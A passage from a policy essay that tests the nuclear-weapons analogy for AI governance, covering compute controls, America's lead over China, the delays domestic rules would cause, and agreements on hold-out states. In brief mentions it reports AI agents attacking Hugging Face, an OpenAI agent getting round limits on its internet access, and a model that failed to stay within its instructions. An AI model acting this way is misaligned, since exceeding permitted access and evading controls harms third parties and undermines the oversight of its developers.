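For AI, he proposes building verification into the chips. A chip could keep a log of its activity that would reveal any tampering, and inspectors could check the logs without seeing the owner's data or code. Governments have accepted similar compromises before. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on an open missile while a soft cover hid the design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost governments about as much as they already accept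 for nuclear inspections, or less.

The good record of nuclear verification rests on only a few known attempts to cheat, so nobody can be sure how well even the best systems would handle many. Baker's conclusion also depends on secure chip technology that still needed development when he wrote, and it covers only very large training runs on specialised chips. He acknowledges that an agreement would work only if countries outside it were cautious, behind, deterred or otherwise blocked. His evidence is therefore more relevant to catching a member that cheats than to stopping a non-member such as North Korea.

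### A secret that is also the finished product

Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. But the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and a chemical plant to make the plutonium. The Nth Country Experiment showed that three physicists could work out a design without spies, but they too would still have had to make the plutonium.

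Whoever steals a model's weights gets the finished product. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to model weights, because published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the huge amount of compute that training took. The nearest equivalent would be a finished bomb that anyone could copy for free. As far as is publicly known, no nuclear-armed state has ever sold or given a nuclear weapon to another country.

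Nuclear transfers are also easier to notice than transfers of AI models. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country helping another build the bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, while intelligence agencies watch the few states able to do so. By contrast, the 465 GB version of GLM-5.3 fits on a portable drive.

Even excellent security may not keep rivals far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project is one of the works Hatz reviewed, concludes that important ideas would leak from an AI project as secretive as Los Alamos and that rival teams would stay close behind.

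Controls on fissile material worked because a state had to make the material or persuade someone to supply it before it could get a bomb. The nuclear comparison fails on this point, in small states' favor, because a state can get an AI model without making or buying the equipment that trained it.

### One bomb deters, but one model does not lead

A nuclear weapon's power to deter depends little on whether other countries have better ones. If North Korea can destroy a single city, its enemies have a strong reason not to invade. A reactor design from the 1950s was good enough for North Korea in 2006 because the standard a bomb had to meet to deter an invasion had not risen.

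A developer leads in AI only relative to others, and it loses that lead when another developer releases something better. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If a state had started building a cluster that year for a training run of the same size and had taken five years, it would have finished in 2025 with about 1/1,600 of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. Better methods would have made its model much stronger than GPT-3, but xAI could use better methods too. North Korea took 27 years from starting work on its reactor to its first nuclear test, and at that speed it would never have come close to leading in AI.

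Some uses of an old model also lose value in a way that an old bomb does not. An attack on a known software flaw stops working once the victim installs the fix. An attacker with an unchanging model would increasingly have to target people who don't update their systems, although there are many of them.

The first few bombs bring most of the protection against invasion, even though the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing long after each could destroy the other, and North Korea is still adding to its arsenal. Klyman and Piliero list advantages that don't level off as unique to AI. That goes too far as a general rule, because on some tasks a better model hardly helps past a certain point. But it does describe the contest for the best general model, where the nuclear comparison fails and North Korea is at a disadvantage as a result.

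### The falling price of a fixed ability

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6.2 kg of plutonium. The US Department of Energy has since disclosed that 4 kg can be enough. The plutonium needed for a bomb has therefore fallen by about a third in 80 years. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a third in less than three months.

Fissile material did get easier to make. The huge American enrichment plants of the 1940s and 1950s forced uranium gas through porous barriers and used about 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges do for the same work. Centrifuges let Pakistan, and later North Korea, enrich uranium in much smaller buildings. But that was one large improvement spread over decades, and a state still needs thousands of precisely made centrifuges.

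For AI, Sastry and colleagues expect progress in chips and methods to erode many controls on compute. They suggest that such controls may affect when and to whom an ability spreads more than whether it spreads. The nuclear record encourages too much optimism about these controls, since the requirements for producing fissile material did not become several times smaller between 1990 and 1991.

### Civilian uses and private owners

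Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear weapons are much easier to control than AI because there is a sharp line between civilian and military use. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has sought such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no such line, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent.

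They overstate how clear the line is between civilian and military nuclear work. They write that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France does it to recycle fuel from its power stations, and Japan's eight tonnes of plutonium came from its civilian programme. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it further for bombs. Inspectors can, however, measure enrichment. Most reactor fuel is below 5 per cent uranium-235, compared with about 90 per cent for a weapon, whereas no instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model.

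Divyansh Kaushik, one of the critics Hatz cites, stresses that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Denying a country AI technology therefore does more harm to civilian uses. A country that can't have centrifuges can still buy reactor fuel, but one that can't have advanced chips may lose their use in hospitals, universities and businesses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These are good reasons not to treat every AI system like a weapon. They count for less against controls on the few very large clusters that train frontier models, because users such as hospitals don't need clusters of that size.

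Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in a 2021 article that military competition in AI doesn't fit the usual definition of an arms race, and that believing in a race could lead countries to cut corners on testing. Hatz finds broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI isn't a specific weapon. Scharre's warning also applies to the objection to domestic rules, since a government that wrongly believes North Korea is about to take the lead might drop safety tests for no benefit.

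Private ownership is less of an obstacle. Klyman and Piliero say that governments lack a monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge behind advanced AI, so companies have both the means and the incentive to find loopholes. But nuclear inspections already cover many private energy companies, as Baker notes, so a government can open a company's site to inspectors. A bigger difference is that some AI companies publish their models' weights to attract customers, which no nuclear company has done with weapons.

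### No Hiroshima

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed every government what a nuclear weapon could do. AI has caused nothing comparable. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states must agree on what a global danger is, and that it is credible, before they will act together against it. He wrote that nobody had yet established a credible way for AI to destroy the world.

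Some dangers have since become clearer. The software flaws that Mythos Preview found give governments a definite harm to prepare for, but that is still a long way from a path to human extinction. AI may also do its damage gradually. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), says that comparisons with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack are misleadingly simple and encourage all-or-nothing thinking.

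Stewart is right that shared fear helped, but it worked slowly. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of Hiroshima, and states did not sign the NPT until 1968. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A disaster caused by AI might likewise be followed by years of rivalry before any agreement.

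Controls can also improve without a disaster. Governments gave nuclear inspectors wider powers in the 1990s because Iraq had nearly built a bomb. A near miss with AI might have a similar effect, provided that governments agreed on what had nearly happened. They don't currently share a view of the danger of AI, as they did of nuclear weapons after 1945, which makes it harder to persuade them to accept burdensome controls.

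### What carries over to North Korea

North Korea's leaders kept funding their nuclear weapons programme through a famine, broke a treaty and accepted decades of sanctions. They might do the same for AI if they believed their survival depended on it.

The technical side of North Korea's nuclear program applies poorly to AI, because the program's goal did not change and the country mined its own uranium. Citing the North Korean bomb as evidence that North Korea could take the lead in AI overlooks both advantages.

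But the countries that failed to get the bomb are no reason for confidence about AI either. Libya had centrifuges but too few people who could make them work. A government in a similar position today could download GLM-5.3 and have it running on a single server within days. That might be enough for hacking or fraud, though it would not give the government the lead in AI.

### If arriving late is enough

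Continued progress at the frontier protects the leaders only while second-best AI is much less useful than the best. Some abilities could be dangerous no matter who has them or how late they get them. For instance, if a model could guide a small team through making a pandemic virus, a state could use it to cause a catastrophe even if its rivals had better models. AI would then be more like nuclear weapons, because reaching a fixed level of capability would be enough to make a state dangerous.

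Those who fear superintelligence expect such a threshold. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the Canadian ethics committee that people who warned about nuclear weapons had been right, according to openparliament.ca. He said that a general system able to automate the process of automation would be "different in kind" from earlier technologies. Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour argued before the same committee that nobody could control a superintelligence. If he is right, one built in Pyongyang ten years late would be as deadly as one built in California.

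Even then, the leading companies would probably reach the threshold first, so they would be the more urgent danger. North Korea would become the main concern only if the leaders stopped before the threshold and did not resume. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, or whether more compute would be enough. Suppose it would take 10^28 FLOP with current methods, 20 times as much as Grok 4 took. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the state with 1,000 H100s could attempt it after about four years. If it fell only twofold a year because the leaders had stopped, the state would need almost 11 years.

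Belfield and Baker differ on how a compute threshold should change over time. Belfield describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for extra scrutiny, which regulators would raise so that it affected only the few largest systems. Baker wants any threshold to keep covering high-risk development even as that development needs less compute. Raising the threshold makes sense if the danger comes from the newest systems, but it has to fall if the danger is a fixed ability.

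A compute threshold meant to control a fixed ability would have to fall fast. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years of sixfold annual improvement, which one server with eight H100s could supply in about seven weeks. If the improvement were only threefold a year, 100 H100s could still do the job in four months. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would eventually have to account for individual servers. Fixing the target makes the nuclear comparison closer, but it still fails because the compute required keeps falling, whereas governments have not had to worry that a gram of plutonium might one day be enough for a bomb.

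Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that someone might control a superintelligence. They argue that its sole owner could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power and reshape the world on its own terms. The leader might then be able to stop a later state from finishing or using its own system. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but they argue that a superintelligence would confer a much greater advantage. On this view, the lead matters more than it did with nuclear weapons, and North Korea would have more to fear from the leaders than they would from it, because it is one of the states least likely to build a superintelligence first.

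In the table, the last column compares a small hostile state's position in AI with its position in trying to build a bomb.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? | Small state's position in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Yes for scarcity, less so for monitoring | Similar for training |
| Concentration of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled good | One to three companies at many steps | Yes, and AI is more concentrated | Worse |
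| Detectability | Small enrichment plants, but traceable particles | Huge frontier clusters, but no radiation or particles | Only for large clusters | Worse at the frontier, better for a small cluster |
| Copying | A stolen design still needs fissile material | Stolen or published weights are a finished model | No | Much better |
| Fixed or moving target | A few crude bombs deter | A lead needs constant renewal | No, unless some fixed ability is dangerous enough | Much worse for leading |
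| Trend in cost | Material per bomb down by about a third in 80 years | Compute for a fixed ability falls several-fold a year | No | Much better for catching up with older models |
| Civilian use and private ownership | Measurable line between fuel and bomb material; private energy companies under inspection | No measurable line; companies own most chips and some publish weights | Poorly for use, partly for ownership | Better |
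| Shared perception of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable event | No | Better, because controls are harder to agree |

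## Would strict domestic rules hand the lead to another country?

If a country is L months ahead of its nearest rival and a domestic rule delays its progress by d months, its lead shrinks to L − d months, assuming the rival's pace doesn't change. The rival moves ahead if d is greater than L.

Here d means lost progress rather than a delayed release. A company that holds back a finished model for three months loses sales, but it may lose little of its technical lead if it keeps training the next model.

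*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that L can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. The test requires the forward-looking gap, but that is a forecast, so most published figures give the backward-looking one. The two are equal only if the follower gets from its current ability to the leader's as fast as the leader did.

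### Who is in second place?

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and Epoch AI puts the two countries far ahead of everyone else. The lead in question, L, is therefore America's lead over China.

North Korea would need a much longer American delay than China would to take the lead. Under the earlier example's generous assumptions, including 6,600 smuggled H100s, North Korea would take nearly two years to match a new model trained with as much compute as Grok 4. Given its present lag, China would have taken the lead more than a year before that. North Korea could come first only if China stopped too, which an American law can't force it to do.

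### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI estimates that American AI models lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the lead about nine months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a lower estimate of three to six months.

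Single releases can make the lead look much smaller or larger. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a model near the frontier that cost 40 per cent less. But Kimi K3 then did far worse than the strongest closed models in the British and American browser tests. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that China's lag might be growing to nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap came from a recent change in the index's method, which lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

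The hardware gap suggests a longer lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese companies rent abroad. From past trends, IFP calculates that this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The catch-up formula gives about 19 months for a 16-fold gap if compute requirements fall sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

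Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from Chinese hardware. Either Chinese developers use their chips better, or they benefit from American work. The explanation affects whether strict American rules would hand China the lead, because a rival that depends on the leader may slow down when the leader does.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He uses them to argue for regulation, because if leads disappear that quickly, giving up safety rules brings only a brief advantage. But a short lead also leaves less room for rules that cause delay, so the same figures can be used to argue against regulation.

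For the test, seven months is a reasonable central value for L, with four as the cautious one.

### Tests and audits

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the lightest kind of rule. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and not punish whistleblowers.

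Two non-profit organisations, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander puts their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He expects OpenAI's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost.

The figure of one thousandth depends on that very high training cost. $25 million is 5 per cent of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But a company's testing team works on all its models, so the company's whole budget is a better comparison. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so $25 million a year is less than a thousandth of its annual compute spending at that rate.

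A bigger weakness is that the estimate counts only the cost of running the tests. People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a company with 1 per cent less to spend could reach the same ability about two days later. Even a 10 per cent cost would delay it by less than three weeks. Both delays are far below the cautious value of L.

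Neither the RAISE Act nor the EU's AI Act makes developers wait for official approval before releasing a model. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It also covers anyone who sells such a model in Europe, so a Chinese company with European customers has the same duties as an American one.

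Some of these rules could lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased weights from theft, which should make spying harder. Abiri says that clear rules often speed up innovation, but much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation.

Alexander is more worried about rules for the users of AI. A 2024 Colorado law would have required schools, hospitals and employers to assess each year whether their AI systems discriminate. That would hardly slow the companies that train models, but it might discourage small organisations from using them. According to Alexander, China hopes to win by putting AI into factories and weapons faster than America does. A test based on who has the best model doesn't measure how quickly each country does this.

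### Licences and waiting periods

The delay from licensing depends on how quickly the regulator works. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months and a priority review in six. If AI developers had to pause development during a review, a six-month review would use up most of a seven-month lead, and a ten-month review would use up all of it.

The total delay depends on what the developer may do while it waits for a review. If the licence covers only public release, work on the next model can continue and the delay stays at one review period. If the developer also needs permission to begin each new model, and can't get it until the last one has passed, the delays add up. With three months for each review, the third generation would be nine months late.

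In a second essay on slowing AI, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule between a test and a licence. The government could block dangerous models, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled the effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland estimated that the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try on its own, would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively if developers kept to it throughout.

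These are median forecasts from a model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. A five-month delay would cut a seven-month lead to two months and more than erase a four-month lead. America could therefore lose its lead if the agency used its power to extend the wait.

### Caps and long pauses

A cap's effect depends on whether it cuts the leaders' compute by a percentage or sets a fixed ceiling. If every American company had to give up half its compute, the delay would be about four and a half months at the same sixfold rate. America would still have eight times as much compute as China, and if both countries kept expanding at the same rate, the delay wouldn't grow. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

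A fixed ceiling is much stricter. PauseAI's proposed international limit of 10^25 FLOP is a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If only American developers had to obey it, they would immediately fall back about 26 months and lose more ground each year as Chinese training runs grew.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the best-known recent case for slowing down. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on making AI do what people intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, AI was helping to build its successors, and in July of that year a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

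A one-year pause by America alone would turn a seven-month lead into a five-month deficit, and a two-year pause would put it 17 months behind. Amodei instead proposes that companies keep training, but at a pace that leaves time for safety work. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and the last step would be an attempt to include authoritarian governments. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges that America's lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves.

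Amodei also wants to extend America's lead over China. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). His second essay answers the China objection only briefly, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

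That may be true of the 60-to-90-day wait, but it is doubtful for the extra year or two. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, so even two years would be too short. Since America's lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that a slowdown probably needs an agreement with China. He would have American companies pause their research as soon as possible to show Beijing that they are serious about a slowdown. If negotiations failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This keeps d below L in principle, but the government would have to know how close China was and restart the work in time.

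Beijing's reaction to the first essay shows how hard it is to lengthen the lead while seeking China's cooperation. Within two days of Amodei publishing it, China's commerce ministry had condemned a plan under which China would both slow down and accept fewer chips.

### Small delays that add up

A defender of the objection can grant that no single testing law would lose the race, but reply that governments rarely stop at one law and that each new one may look affordable by itself. Ten rules that each raised costs by 1 per cent would delay the leaders by about 20 days. If each raised costs by 10 per cent, the total cost would be 2.6 times as high and the delay would be more than six months, nearly the whole lead. Alexander grants that ten such rules could change the outcome of a close race, though he thinks the next proposals (outside audits and location checks for chips) would add only about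 another 1 per cent to costs.

A country with strict rules could also lose researchers, who can move abroad much more easily than a whole laboratory can. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them are now staying there to work. If a long pause left American companies with less interesting work to offer, some of those who emigrated might go home. They would take their experience to China, which is in second place and would have the chips to use it.

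Delays might also matter more as AI takes on a larger role in research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese companies are copying American models just as AI begins to speed up AI development. If the first country to automate research then moves ahead faster and faster, a rule that delays a country by three months at the wrong time could eventually leave it much further behind than that. The effect could also favour the side with more chips, because it can run more automated researchers. Epoch AI expects this could widen the gap between companies with plenty of compute and those with little.

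The objection is hardest to answer for a permanent national cap. If the leading country stops advancing, a rival with enough chips, money and people to continue would eventually overtake it, even without learning anything from it.

### Would China slow down too?

The test assumes that China would carry on at its old pace. That may be wrong, because Chinese developers benefit from American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another.

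IFP starts from the 13-month lead that American compute should produce and calculates that distillation alone lets China recover about six and a half months of it. That would explain most of the difference between the lead expected from chips and the lead seen in models. ChinaTalk also counts the other kinds of drafting and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

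Experiments confirm that distillation can work very well, at least on narrow tests. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Knowledge also spreads without distillation. After Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months. Epoch AI recounts that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

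Some Chinese executives see the dependence as a problem. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make overtaking difficult. The ban was also reportedly meant to avoid angering the White House.

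How much distillation helps is much less certain than whether it helps. IFP had few experiments to calibrate its estimate against, mainly DeepSeek's. Epoch AI found that the benefit varied enormously between a mathematics test and a science test, and it guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. American companies also get ideas from what DeepSeek publishes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a useful start but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress, which would continue without it.

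Events in late 2026 could have provided a better test of how much distillation matters, but nobody can yet separate the effect of reduced distillation from that of tighter chip rules. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind, and Tom's Hardware reports that they may be doing so. But Washington had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips.

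The effect of an American slowdown also depends on whether it delays releases or stops research. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held finished models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months for something new to copy, so the real gap might not shrink. If American research stopped altogether, Chinese developers could still copy the models already on sale, and would lose that help only as they caught up.

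Under a complete American halt, a seven-month lead would therefore last seven months if China kept its present speed, and perhaps 14 if it had to close the whole gap on its own. The last column of the table assumes the slower case, in which China loses half a month for every month America loses, though nobody has measured that share. A minus sign means that America would be behind.

| Rule in the United States alone | Delay | Lead left if L is 4 months | Lead left if L is 7 months | If L is 7 and China slows half as much |
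|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits that add 1 per cent to costs | 2 days | About 4 | About 7 | About 7 |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | 2 to 4 weeks | 3 to 3.5 | 6 to 6.5 | About 6.5 |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 | 4.5 to 6 |
| One-year halt | 12 months | −8 | −5 | 1 |
| Two-year halt | 24 months | −20 | −17 | −5 |

Followers' dependence on the leader could thus let a country keep its lead through a one-year halt, but not a two-year one. Under testing rules, the country would keep its lead even without that dependence. *America First* expresses hope that coordination among American companies could slow open models everywhere and preserve the American lead, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

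### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped some of its work in 2026. It said on 18 August that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in tests, according to The Wall Street Journal.

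No rival state took the lead after OpenAI's pauses. Tom's Hardware later ranked Anthropic first, with OpenAI, Google and Meta also ahead of the best Chinese model. If anyone gained from the pauses, it was probably Anthropic.

The events of 2026 are weak evidence about a national pause. The August stoppage lasted only weeks, and other American companies kept advancing the frontier while OpenAI waited. China was losing access to rented chips and American outputs at the same time, which could have hidden any gain it made. A partial stop may also slow progress very little. In Lifland's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The events of 2026 count against the claim that any pause loses the race, but they can't show what a year-long pause would do.

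### An argument about China

American officials often cite the AI race to argue against rules of any kind. In late September 2026 President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Kumari quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours).

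Sacks's estimate of the lead agrees with Epoch AI's, but his conclusion doesn't follow for every rule. Even if every month counts, a two-day delay is less than a tenth of a month, and the rule that causes it may prevent an accident that would lead to a much longer halt. His warning applies more strongly to a licence that takes half a year.

Supporters of a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws told voters that America couldn't "let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare, and a technology lobbyist said that different rules in each state would slow the country down. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but it didn't become law. Democrats use similar language. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". OpenAI, which has since called for national regulation, told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist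 Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Alexander accuses some of these people of inconsistency, because they oppose safety rules in the name of the race but favour selling advanced chips to China. He cites IFP's projections for 2026, in which America would add 31 times as much AI compute as China if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Generous chip sales would cut the ratio to about two. If America's overall advantage fell from ten times to two, it would lose about 11 months at the same sixfold rate, compared with two days from the testing rules. Those who favour sales reply that blocking them pushes China to build its own chip industry sooner, but that would still take many years.

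All of these politicians and companies name China. Replacing it with North Korea makes the rival sound more frightening, but it removes the part of the argument supported by evidence, which is that China is about seven months behind and has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. It also makes the argument too easy to dismiss, because a critic can point out that North Korea has no large cluster without addressing whether America could stop for two years and stay ahead of China.

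## What can an agreement do about a state that refuses to join?

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable models, hold-out states (those that refuse to join an agreement or later leave it) would matter more than they do now. A small state that follows the leading companies slowly never catches up while they keep advancing, but it would get closer every year if they stopped.

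In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, estimate how soon other developers would catch up if only some countries paused. If America paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. That is a rough judgement, and they add that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence.

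North Korea would probably not be the next developer, because France and the UAE could catch up much sooner. France has Mistral, and the UAE may soon have a gigawatt of Nvidia chips. Both buy their chips from American companies, so the US government could put pressure on them. North Korea would be far harder to persuade.

A halt also increases the reward for staying out of the agreement. Today, a state that slowly trains a model slightly better than the current best gains little, because its rivals will have built better ones before it finishes. During a halt, the same model would be the best in the world, although the state would have fewer new methods to copy while training it.

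### Chips for states that accept the rules

One way to deal with hold-outs is to sell advanced chips only to countries that follow the rules. Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards for the largest training runs, check that members follow them and help spread the benefits. Members would also sign a "Secure Chips Agreement" not to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that changed its mind could regain access.

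This system would not need a hold-out's consent, or inspectors on its territory. Belfield argues that only a few chip-making countries would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects them to refuse chips to a "compute haven", a country whose lax rules attract AI developers. They could start a registry of advanced chips by collecting reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, and future chips might confirm their own location or stop working without regular authorisation.

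Belfield also points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because companies must keep buying new generations to stay competitive. This argument holds under his plan, which lets supervised training continue. Under a complete halt, a stockpile would keep more of its value, because the hold-out would be trying to match models that were no longer improving.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Their tools would include export controls on chips and cloud computing.

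Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compared ways of governing technologies with military uses and concluded that only one multilateral approach has a strong historical precedent. Under this approach, which they call "NPT+", states limit who gets the technology and agree on norms for how its owners use it. Members can deny chips to a state that refuses to join without its consent, but it will follow the norms only if it accepts them or fears the consequences of breaking them.

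The Biden administration already tried to control access to chips worldwide with its "AI diffusion rule", which divided countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The rule grouped countries largely by their relations with Washington, whereas Belfield's agreement would let a country earn access by regulating its developers. But he expects the agency to begin without China, so the Chinese government might see little difference between the two.

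### A halt that covers everyone

Scher and colleagues want a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

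Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10^24.

By the same arithmetic, they could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks. Counting chips alone therefore can't enforce that limit. This is a serious gap because so many strong models are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and they accept that nobody can recall the published ones. A hold-out would start with those published models even if it never obtained another chip.

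The draft gives non-members no right to unsupervised AI. Only members could own chips or factories that might contribute to superintelligence, and they could not sell them to non-members without authorisation. The draft also tries to prevent a state from joining, acquiring the technology and leaving, as North Korea did with the NPT. A member that wanted chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether that member might withdraw.

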